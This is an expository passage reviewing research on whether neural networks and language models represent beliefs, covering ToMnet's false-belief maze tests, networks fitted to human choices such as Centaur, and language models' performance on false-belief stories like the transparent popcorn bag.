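Both embeddings improved prediction. If the reported losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the network gave a new agent's actual next move a probability of about 33% (a geometric average) with neither embedding and about 48% with both. A version with only the mental-state net reached 38%, but this fell to 19% when the designers shuffled that net's outputs, slightly worse than guessing at random among the five possible moves. The prediction net therefore uses the mental-state net's outputs, but these can encode anything about the current episode, such as which way the agent has been heading, so the result does not show that the network uses a belief.

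The embeddings were also hard to read. In a simpler experiment, where agents could see the whole maze, the designers limited the character embedding to two numbers and could see at once which object each agent preferred. Modeling the agents with restricted views took eight numbers, and the designers could find no structure in them until they added an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the embedding carries about each agent. Two of the eight numbers then separated the three kinds of agent, two more showed which object an agent preferred, and the other four went unused. The embedding also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the designers had not known about, one following walls on the left and the other on the right. Earlier arguments held that limited capacity pushes a model to merge similar histories, and here the readable variables appeared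 only when the designers limited capacity. These variables describe an agent's lasting character, but not its current beliefs.

### The swap test

To create false beliefs, the designers gave the four objects a one-in-ten chance of swapping places whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent with memory notices the swap only if it happens inside its window. *Machine Theory of Mind* used 40 such agents for training and 40 others for testing.

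In a scenario modelled on the Sally story, an agent sees its favorite object but must walk to a subgoal before it can come back. The agent sees a swap of the objects only if the subgoal is close. Agents that saw their favorite object disappear became much less likely to turn back, while agents that missed the swap behaved as though nothing had happened. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap, and predicted both patterns correctly.

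The designers then measured how a swap changed the agent's next-move probabilities, and ToMnet's predictions of them, in many random mazes. The agents often changed their next move when the swap was within two squares, the edge of their window, and did not change it otherwise. ToMnet's predictions also changed less when swaps were further away, but there was no sharp boundary, and it predicted that swaps just out of sight would have some effect. It correctly predicted that agents that missed a swap would change course later. When the designers mixed agents with windows of different sizes, ToMnet inferred from past behavior how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions.

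The random-maze measurements looked much the same even when ToMnet had encountered no swaps in training. Without swaps, an object that an agent has seen is always still where the agent saw it. The object's actual location and the place where the agent last saw it therefore predict the agent's behavior equally well, so training does not directly favor learning the second. But the training data do include many cases in which an agent hasn't yet found its favorite object and may pass near it without seeing it. ToMnet could have learned from these cases that things an agent can't see don't affect its next move, and applied this to swaps. "Machine Theory of Mind" attributes the result to training on competent agents with limited views, since ToMnet's architecture is quite ordinary.

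ToMnet thus makes many of the predictions that someone who attributed beliefs would make. When an agent's information is wrong, ToMnet predicts behavior that fits that information rather than the facts, and its predictions depend on which object the agent wants. Other criteria for a belief-like variable are barely tested. Each maze contains only one agent, so ToMnet never has to keep two agents' beliefs apart, and the agents only walk, so it never has to predict both speech and movement from the same belief. The swap test also examines only ToMnet's outputs, so it doesn't show whether the remembered location is a separate variable in the mental-state embedding or is spread through the network in a form that nobody could read or change on its own.

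### Belief reports as training targets

In a second experiment in *Machine Theory of Mind*, ToMnet predicted agents' beliefs explicitly because it was trained on belief reports. The designers first trained the agents to report, at every step, how likely each object was to be on each of the grid's 121 squares or absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports along with the agents' behavior. It learned that agents with smaller fields of view were more likely to report false beliefs.

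This shows that a network can learn to state an agent's beliefs after seeing many correct answers. Only the first experiment bears on whether networks come to represent beliefs without being told to, because ToMnet learned from behavior alone in that experiment. ToMnet's designers doubt that the second method will scale, because it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training and no network could predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

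The agents' reports are also a questionable standard for what they believe. The reports come from the same memory that guides an agent's movements but don't cause those movements, so an agent could in principle report one thing and act on another. Training the agents to report where things were also encouraged them to keep track of those locations. An observer may find beliefs easier to learn from agents trained in a way that encourages something like beliefs than from other agents.

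### Whether the network found a shortcut

*Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) argues that many apparent successes of this kind could come from shortcuts. One example is a computer version of the chimpanzee experiments, in which a subordinate agent learns to take food only when a dominant agent is not watching it. The subordinate may have worked out what the dominant can see, but it could do equally well with a rule about the dominant's position and orientation relative to the food. The paper's list of suspect tasks also includes simulated false-belief tests, where a network might rely on distances and positions.

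The swap test is open to this objection because its agents see everything within their window and nothing outside it, so visibility depends only on distance. A network that did not represent what agents see could pass much of the test by learning that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next move. Such a rule would also explain why ToMnet did not learn a sharp boundary. Mazes with walls that block an agent's view would separate the two explanations, because an object could be close but hidden.

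Several of ToMnet's results count against the simplest version of this shortcut. A single distance rule could not adjust to the size of each agent's window. A rule that ignored distant objects would not predict that an agent will correct its course once it reaches the place where its favorite object used to be. When ToMnet was trained without swaps, it could not have learned a trick specific to them. This partly answers another of Aru and colleagues' objections, that children do not learn about minds by taking the Sally test repeatedly.

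It is also unclear how much a rule has to leave out before it counts as a shortcut. Where the dominant agent stands, which way it faces and what is in the way together determine what it can see. A subordinate that combined these correctly in every arrangement, including new ones, would be computing what the dominant sees. Researchers who study chimpanzees disagree over the same question. The objection that a network is using a shortcut is strongest when the network is trained and tested in one narrow setting, where a cruder rule works just as well.

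Aru and colleagues call these potential shortcuts and don't claim that any particular network used one. They note that people rely on similar rules when they are busy with something else, so using one would not make a network unlike us. Because any game has regularities that a network can exploit, they doubt that harder games would settle whether a network relies on shortcuts. They recommend letting agents learn in open-ended environments, and locating and manipulating the parts of a network that model other agents.

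### Looking inside later networks

Many studies that followed ToMnet supply the mental variables to the network, as ToMnet's second experiment did. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognize a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, using the correct intentions as labels. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) compares observer networks with and without a belief component, and finds that the component improves predictions of where an agent is heading. Such studies can show whether a belief variable is useful, but not whether a network would learn one without being given it.

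The most detailed of these studies, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the benefit can be very small. It simulates pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly think that up to five are closed. The network learns from labels to infer each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. It then has to predict the destination from these inferences and the path so far, without direct access to the pedestrian's history.

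Removing the belief variable changed the network's accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point, while removing preferences greatly reduced it. The network was also poor at identifying false beliefs. Its F1 score, which penalizes both places wrongly marked as closed and closed places missed, peaked at 40% early in training and ended at 33%. Doering and colleagues attribute the decline to training that increasingly favored accurate destinations over accurate beliefs. In this setting, then, training to predict behavior made the network slightly worse at representing belief. One reason may be that a false belief affects the destination only when it rules out somewhere the pedestrian would otherwise have gone, and the path so far often shows that they are going elsewhere.

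The network did use its belief variable, however. Changing the variable to represent the pedestrian's actual destination as closed reliably lowered the predicted probability of going there. A variable can therefore pass an intervention test and still contribute almost nothing to accuracy. Training might never have produced this variable without the labels.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Overcooked to find out which variables appear without labels. They rewarded the agents only for delivering soup and, early in training, for steps towards cooking it. Partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The researchers then trained probes to read these two speeds from the agent's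 memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. If the partner changed halfway through, the agent's memory shifted to match the new partner, and the agent reassigned the jobs.

Agents that trained with the same variety of partners but could not direct them had much less information about partners' speed in their memory. This supports the idea that a network learns about others only to the extent that the knowledge affects what it should do. But the probes did better on these agents' counterparts that had trained with only one partner and so had no reason to learn how partners differ. Slow partners presumably leave different traces in the kitchen, such as fewer onions in the pot, and a probe can detect these whether or not the agent uses them. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the agents' memory,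 so the better evidence that agents used information about speed is that they gave each partner the jobs that partner did faster. Speed is also much simpler to represent than a belief, which depends on what the partner has seen and can be false.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by automata, simple machines with hidden states that respond to one another's outputs. The number of combinations of hidden states grows exponentially with the number of automata. In one setup, each automaton has nine possible conditions, so an observer of five automata needs 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers to assign a probability to every combination, but only 5 × 8 = 40 to track each automaton separately. The transformers tracked each automaton separately. In a system of two automata, linear probes recovered the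 correct probabilities for each almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

The researchers then replaced the network's estimate for one automaton with an estimate taken from a different sequence, and left the estimate for the other automaton unchanged. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what they should have been under the new estimate. Such edits did not work well for some other systems. Where they did, they are good evidence that a predictor can learn a variable that belongs to one agent and use it to make predictions, which meets the first and last of the six criteria.

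The "beliefs" in the paper's title, though, are predictive states, the transformer's own estimates of what state each automaton is in, like the neighbour's 70% and 30%. The automata's states are not about anything, so none of them can be a false belief. The separation also depends on observing everything that passes between the agents. In another system, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one automaton's outputs, and even an ideal observer could no longer track the two automata separately and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. People who predict Sally rarely know everything she has seen and heard, so a network trained on records of human behavior would usually face this harder case.

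Artificial agents are also far simpler than people. Each of ToMnet's agents has one lasting preference and beliefs about five things on a grid. More importantly, the designers of artificial agents partly decide whether the agents have beliefs for a network to find. Doering and colleagues programmed their simulated pedestrians to choose where to go by consulting a list of places they think are open. A network that recovered this list would have found a real part of how the simulated pedestrians make decisions, but this would not be evidence against Churchland, who doubts that people work that way.

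## Networks fitted to human choices

A network that learns to predict real human choices gives more direct evidence about belief than one that predicts simulated pedestrians, because nobody programmed people to have beliefs. Researchers usually train a flexible network to predict each person's next choice from what that person has seen and done so far in an experiment. They then compare its predictions for new people with those of a cognitive model, a short set of equations written by a psychologist. If the network does better, they try to find out what it has learned that the equations leave out. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues suggested making this comparison one decision at a time, because a theory most needs improving on the decisions that a network predicts much better than the theory does.

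People are not perfectly consistent, so even an ideal predictor would get some of their choices wrong. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling and use large networks to estimate it. A hand-written model that scores close to the ceiling has probably captured most of what is predictable.

### Gambles and board games

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this kind. In one, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles, and it captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. It recovered the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice. On this curve, each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. The network also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on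 context in ways that no theory had described. Both findings concern what people want more than what they believe, because a problem that states the odds leaves a careful reader little to be mistaken about.

Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted networks to 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of four-in-a-row. They used the networks to find systematic failures in a cognitive model that searches ahead using rules of thumb, which were not visible in the raw data. Both players see the whole board, so hidden information can't cause either to be wrong about where the pieces are. A player can still overlook a threat and wrongly think a move is safe, but a network could predict that mistake from the arrangement of the pieces, without a variable for what the player thinks.

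### A value and a belief after a reversal

Other experiments ask people to learn from rewards, and two quite different variables can explain how they do it. Suppose Sally is playing two slot machines, one that pays out on 80% of pulls and one that pays out on 20%. She has been winning on the left machine when the casino secretly swaps the two machines.

A learned value works like a gambler's estimate of a slot machine's payout rate. Sally has one estimate for each machine, and a pull moves only the estimate for the machine she played, here by 30% of the way towards the result. She could instead hold a belief about which machine is currently good. If she starts 90% sure it is the left one, a loss on the left multiplies that 90% by 0.2 and the remaining 10% by 0.8, according to Bayes' rule. This gives 0.18 and 0.08, so she is now 69% sure that the left machine is the good one. For simplicity,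 the table ignores the chance of further swaps.

| Losses in a row on the left | Learned value, left | Learned value, right | Belief that left is good | Expected payout, left | Expected payout, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 90% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 12% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 3% | 0.22 | 0.78 |

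If Sally always plays the machine that looks better, she switches after two losses when she relies on the belief and after four when she relies on learned values. But an early switch does not by itself show that she relies on the belief. If she used learned values but moved her estimates by 60% instead of 30%, the left machine's value would fall to 0.13 after two losses, and she would switch then too.

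The machine she hasn't touched provides a better clue. If she has a belief about which machine is good, losses on the left raise the payout she expects on the right, but they leave the right machine's learned value at 0.20. If the casino then offers her a third machine after two losses, and she knows it pays out 45% of the time, she will prefer the right machine if she goes by the belief, but will never prefer it to the third if she goes by learned values, however fast she learns. If a friend told her about the swap, her belief would also change at once, while a value that only rewards can change would stay the same until she next pulled a lever.

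A modeler could add a rule that raises the right machine's value after each loss on the left one. With two machines, this rule would behave much like the belief, and a network could learn it too. What the network has learned therefore matters more than whether a researcher calls it a value or a belief.

### Centaur

The largest project of this kind is Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B that Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned on human choices. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with over 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. They trained only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

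Centaur gave the choices of participants left out of its training an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean). Hand-written cognitive models gave them about 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave them about 56%. Centaur beat the hand-written models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also did better on some new experiments, including one with three slot machines, although no experiment in its training data had exactly three.

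One of the tasks, the two-step task, requires something like a belief about how the world works. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) describes its usual form. A player first chooses between two options, which in a common version are spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's usual planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses between two more options, whose chances of reward slowly drift. If she takes the first ship, lands on the second ship's usual planet and wins, her next choice depends on her strategy. She will take the first ship again if she simply repeats whatever led to a reward, but if she uses what she knows about the routes, she will take the second, which is more likely to bring her back to that planet.

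When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, some runs looked like pure reward learning, some like pure use of the ships' routes, and others like a mixture, as people's choices do. This behavior depends on information about the routes, but it does not show how Centaur stores that information. Centaur's activations also predicted brain activity during the task better than Llama's did. This comparison shows that the activations carry relevant information, but it does not identify any particular variable.

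### What Centaur and smaller models use

A person who has pressed the left button ten times will probably press it again, so a network could predict choices quite well by learning habits alone. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) each tested Centaur on four experiments and reported that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only the past choices. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on the same data as Centaur and tested them on 27 experiments. They replaced the content of the stimuli and rewards with generic placeholders, but kept the past choices and the layout of the text. This destroyed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance.

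That is good evidence that the models use rewards and stimuli as well as habits. But the size of the drop may exaggerate how much they use them. A predictor that only lacked information could guess and should do no worse than chance, so the strange format probably also caused errors of its own.

For new participants in familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly mattered. Eight of their models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, assigned an average probability of about 58% to 60% to the choices people made. A 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur scored within the same range. These averages count every task equally, so they are not comparable with Centaur's 64%. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models ranged from 36% to 45%, and the larger ones did clearly better.

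Models can score similarly on familiar experiments without having learned the same variables, as Dennett's example of Brown and Jones shows. The new experiments are more informative, because a belief variable that serves many tasks should also help with unfamiliar ones. Only three of the 14 models predicted these experiments better than the best model not trained on human choices, so much of what that training added may be specific to particular experiments. Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate the noise ceiling, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They do not regard the models as theories of the mind.

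Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out another limit of the usual test in *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*. Centaur receives the person's real history before each prediction, so it never has to recover from an unusual choice of its own. Binz and colleagues' free-running simulations partly address this, but they covered only three tasks. Cao and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network on human choices in each of 25 tasks, and one of these networks reproduced how people adapt after a reversal. They used the networks as black boxes to judge how human-like AI agents' choices are, so their results don't show whether the network that reproduced this adaptation tracks learned values or a belief about which option is good.

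### Networks small enough to read

One way to find out whether a network has learned belief-like variables is to make it tiny, as Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) did in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. If a recurrent network carries only one or two numbers from one choice to the next, a researcher can plot how each reward or loss changes them.

Sally's learned value for the left machine falls by 0.24 after the first loss, then by 0.17 and 0.12, because each loss is less surprising than the last. Her belief falls by 21 percentage points, then by 33 and 24, because evidence moves it most when she is unsure. A plot of these changes could therefore distinguish the two variables even without labels.

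Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, compared seven kinds of network, including a tiny one, on a task in which 1,392 people chose between two slot machines. The experimenters chose the first four pulls, and people then had either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices because people can use what they learn in later ones. The standard model combines the difference in average reward so far, a bonus for the less familiar machine and random noise. On a scale where 0 means no better than a baseline that uses none of this information, the standard model scored 0.22, the tiny network 0.31 and the best network 0.39. The tiny network thus achieved more than half of the best network's improvement over the standard model.

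But these networks were also given each participant's identity. Without it, they correctly predicted 81.1% of choices in short games and 73.1% in long ones, on average. The standard model, fitted to all participants together, correctly predicted 80.7% and 73.2%. For a typical player, a flexible network apparently adds little to the predictions made from average rewards and familiarity. Long games remained harder to predict for every network, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that people explore partly at random. If they are right, some of what a belief-based model fails to predict is noise, which no other variable would predict either.

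### Language models that write cognitive models

Researchers have also begun to automate the writing of cognitive models. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built DisCo, a system in which a language model writes short programs that predict people's choices. DisCo fits each program to the data and returns the best ones to the language model to improve.

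In one task, 386 people chose among three options. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. Kwon and colleagues started some of their program searches from a learned-value model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The best program from these searches has one learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade, which they interpret as forgetting. It predicts that the longer people have gone without choosing an option, the slower they will be to switch to it when it becomes the best. A belief about when the best option changes could have the opposite effect, because a player who has noticed that it changes every 15 trials has more reason to expect a change the longer the current run has lasted.

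But the evidence for forgetting is slight. Kwon and colleagues used BIC, a score that adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit, so lower is better. The original learned-value model scored 76.06, and the lowest score from any search that started with it was 70.27. Searches that started with no psychological assumptions scored between 70.57 and 70.94, and their best program was a plain learned-value rule without forgetting. They compared these programs with learned-value models, but not with a model that tracks which option is currently good, even though a reversal task is an obvious place to try one.

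In the two-step task, DisCo's best extension of the standard model keeps both reward learning and knowledge of the routes. It adds fading values and a bias that affects whether the player repeats the last first-stage choice after an unrewarded trial. The bias acts directly on the choice without changing what the player has learned about the ships, so it is more like a habit than a belief.

An earlier system, GeCCo, also has a language model write cognitive models. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo's models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-written ones. When Kwon and colleagues tested GeCCo, two of the five runs on each task ended with an invalid program. Some of these programs used a person's choice to predict that same choice, while others calculated probabilities incorrectly. DisCo checks for such errors, and without the checks it sometimes produced rule-breaking programs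 with much better scores. The two systems' valid programs did about equally well on the reversal and two-step tasks under a scoring method closer to GeCCo's own.

Finding familiar variables in these programs is only weak evidence that good predictors converge on them. Language models are trained on text that includes a great deal of psychology, so they are likely to generate values, learning rates and forgetting before anything unfamiliar. Kwon and colleagues also found that the results depended on the model they gave DisCo at the start.

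### Beliefs about the routes

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) added an explicit belief to a model of the two-step task. NeuroCogMap groups the features inside a language model into clusters and labels each cluster with a function. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 people's choices and summaries of the clusters' activity, and it suggested ways to improve the standard cognitive model.

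The standard model assumes that players always use the true odds of 70% and 30% for the ships. The new model estimates what each player would have concluded from her own flights:

T̂(s | a) = (n(a, s) + 1) / (n(a) + 2)

Here n(a, s) is how many times ship a has taken her to planet s, and n(a) is how many times she has taken that ship. Suppose a ship goes to the wrong planet on three of her first four flights. Under the model, she then believes the ship has a (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, chance of going to its usual planet, although the true probability is 70%. About one player in twelve would have luck at least this bad with a given ship.

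This estimate is specific to one player, depends on what she has experienced and can be false. The model combines it with what she wants by multiplying it by the value of what she could get on each planet. It therefore resembles a belief much more closely than a learned value for each ship does. The model also calculates the estimate's uncertainty, which affects how much the player relies on the routes rather than on past rewards.

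Among the other additions, one makes players more likely to repeat a ship after a long run with it, which is a habit. Another, which the researchers call fatigue, is a running average of how often the player has recently failed to respond. That could reflect tiredness, but also boredom or distraction. A third tracks how surprising recent rewards have been and has no everyday name.

Sun and colleagues compared the models using AIC, a score that adds twice the number of parameters to a measure of misfit. The new model had the lower, and so better, score on both sets of players, with 262.45 against the standard model's 268.77 on one and 465.95 against 478.29 on the other. But it has 24 parameters instead of 5. On the first set, its misfit was about 44 points lower and its parameter penalty was 38 points higher. BIC has a heavier penalty, about 5.5 points per parameter with 250 trials per player,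 and would favor the standard model by about 60 points on both sets. The comparison also tests all the additions together, so it does not show that the belief about the routes improved the predictions. GPT-5.2 proposed this belief, so it was not discovered inside a network fitted to choices.

### What better predictions imply about belief

When a network predicts choices better than a belief-based model, either belief is the wrong variable or the model is missing other variables. Suppose Sally updates her belief about the slot machines exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but repeats her last choice out of habit one time in five. A network that learns both patterns will predict her choices better than a model with only the belief, even though she does have a belief. A fairer test would add the habit to the belief-based model, then remove the belief and measure how much worse the predictions become.

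The refinements of the two-step model seem to add to it more than they replace parts of it. DisCo and NeuroCogMap both kept learned values and knowledge of the routes, and added habits and fading memories. This would be expected if the older models were incomplete, but systems that start from those models may also tend to stay close to them.

Some human errors call for variables that folk psychology lacks. In memory experiments, people who try to recall the color of one object sometimes report the color of another, especially if the two were close together. In *SETTING UP FOR FAILURE*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce these "swap errors", using artificial data from a model they had tuned by hand. Most evidence suggests that people store both colors correctly and then retrieve the wrong one. If a predictor represented such an error as a belief that the object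 was red, it might wrongly predict that the person would give the same answer a minute later.

The larger problem is that most of these experiments give the network the same information as the person. For a pull or two after the casino swaps the machines, Sally has a false belief about which one is good. A network trained on such games can still predict her choices correctly, because its input doesn't reveal the swap either. Training therefore doesn't require the network to separate what Sally thinks from what its own input suggests. ToMnet, by contrast, received the whole maze, including changes that the agents could not see. Researchers could create a similar test by adding the machines' true payouts to the network's input and checking whether its predictions still followed what Sally had experienced.

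Tasks about other people's minds are also rare in this work. *S1CogBench* (2026), a benchmark of 24 experiments for models of human decisions, includes only one on false beliefs. In one of the studies that Binz and colleagues used, participants predicted how either people or an artificial agent would play simple economic games. Centaur, simulating a participant, predicted the people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Human participants are also better at predicting people than the artificial agent. Predicting people's choices requires some knowledge of how people play, but a model could have that knowledge without representing what any particular player believes.

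## How language models do on false-belief tests

Centaur began as an ordinary language model, which learns by predicting the next word in human-written text, and part of that task is predicting people's behavior. To continue "Sally came back for her marble and looked in the", a model has to predict what Sally does, or at least what an author would have her do. In an argument or an email, the next word often depends on what the writer knows.

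Predicting text differs from predicting behavior because text already contains the words "thinks" and "believes". Training on text therefore supplies many labelled beliefs, much as ToMnet's designers did when they trained it on agents' belief reports. *Making sense of transformer success* argues that interpreting sentences with such verbs, and writing new ones, requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states. Authors also choose what to mention, and a story in which someone secretly moves a marble usually goes on to describe a search in the wrong place. A model could therefore learn how these stories end without learning why the character looks there.

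### The bag of popcorn

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford tested several language models on false-belief stories and concluded that theory of mind may have emerged in them as a by-product of training. He argued that either the tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or those models don't have it and psychologists need to rethink the tests.

In one of the stories Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 to complete, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside, the model gave "popcorn" a 100% probability. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99%. The model's output distinguished what was in the bag from what Sam thought was in it.

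In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story by making the bag out of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should no longer believe the label. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" in this and other versions, both as what Sam believes is in the bag and as what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag.

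| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | "Chocolate" as her belief | "Chocolate" as what she loves eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |

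With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a 58% chance of being what Sam loves eating, while still predicting with near certainty that she believed the bag held chocolate. These answers are inconsistent, because her delight at finding the bag depends on what she thinks is in it. A single belief variable behind both predictions would have kept them consistent. The partly correct answer was also fragile, since an accidental double space before one sentence made "chocolate" more likely again.

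Ullman also altered a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In one version, Mark phones John to tell him about the move, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 97% probability to John thinking the cat was in the basket. In another version, it assigned a 99% probability to *Mark* thinking so, although Mark had put the cat in the box. A belief-like variable has to belong to one agent, but the model assigned the same belief to both men.

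Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. In a passage reproduced in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski notes that Ullman based his eight altered stories on only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks.

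Later evidence on unaltered stories was stronger. For the version of his study published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorized them. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. On *ToMBench* (2024), a broader set of newly written questions, GPT-4 beat people on false beliefs but scored about 11 percentage points below them overall. Its designers point out that false-belief stories tend to follow the same pattern, which makes them a poor guide to theory of mind in general.

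### What goes wrong with the transparent bag

GPT-4 did not solve the problem of the transparent bag. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues systematically tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on stories of this kind, and each model answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two foods would have scored 50%.

A model might fail a false-belief test because it doesn't account for people being able to see through transparent things, which would be an error about physical objects more than about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this by adding the missing inferences to the story one at a time. They used 14 stories and asked each model about each version 20 times.

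GPT-4's accuracy began at 20%. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through", or adding that anyone could see inside, made no difference. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story stated that the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when it also stated that she recognized what was inside. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same help.

The longer ending might have helped only by drawing attention away from the label or towards the character's mind. To check, the researchers tried two other endings. Stating that she recognized what the label said gave 27%, and stating that she visualized what was inside gave 56%. Attention therefore explains some of the improvement, but most of the rest seems to come from stating that she recognized the contents.

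Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that many of the errors come from a limited model of the world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. That is only partly convincing, because spelling out the physical fact did not help. The difficulty was in inferring what the character knows from what she looks at, and tracking what an agent could learn is one of the criteria for a belief-like variable. But when the story supplied that inference, GPT-4 usually drew the right conclusion about what she loves eating, which a model that always trusted the label could not have done. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do. They also note that Strachan and colleagues' human participants did relatively badly on the transparent version, so failing it can't show that someone has no concept of belief.

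### Forty-one open models

Most of this dispute concerned a few commercial models whose size and training data were secret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 publicly downloadable models from five families. They wanted to know how much of people's performance a learner could acquire from the statistics of language alone.

In one of the researchers' 12 scenarios, David leaves wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In half of the versions, David sees her move it. The passage ends either with "David thinks the wine is in the" or with David looking for it. The researchers also varied which place they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, and mentioned each place twice, so a model could not succeed by choosing the place mentioned most often or most recently. This gave 16 versions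 of each scenario, or 192 passages.

For each passage they calculated

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 6% and "fridge" 3%, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are log 2, or about 0.69. They should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%. Of the 613 people who each completed one passage, about 82.7% answered correctly. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text and further training to follow instructions had no clear effect. Seven additional large models, most with about 70 billion parameters, all responded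 to what the character had seen, but they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, below the best of the original 41.

Trott and colleagues then used the models to predict the human answers. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. For every model, adding whether David saw the move to the log odds improved the prediction a great deal, which should not happen if language statistics are enough to explain how people respond to what a character saw. Whether David saw the move also changed people's answers more than it changed those of any of the 41 models. These results show a limit on what these models have learned from text, but a better learner might get more from it.

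Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place when the last sentence used "thinks" rather than "looks", whether or not the character had seen the move. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that saying someone "thinks" something hints that it may be false, since a speaker who was sure of it could have said "knows". A model can learn this convention from text. David should look for the wine where he thinks it is, so the effect of wording also means that people's answers depend on more than the belief they attribute to him.

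### Stating a belief and predicting the action

In one false-belief test, four-year-olds saw Sally try to keep a fish away from a sick kitten. Many could state her false belief but could not predict what she would do because of it. Language models often have the same difficulty.

*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a model answering questions about beliefs better than it acted on them. The researchers took about 500 stories like Sally's and added that two characters planned to use the object soon. GPT-4 answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly, but when it had to choose which character to tell where the object was, it picked the mistaken one only 50% of the time. Guessing would have scored 26%, and human raters almost always agreed on the answer. The models did much better when the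 researchers added where the mistaken character would look. However, this test measures the model's own choice rather than its prediction of someone else's.

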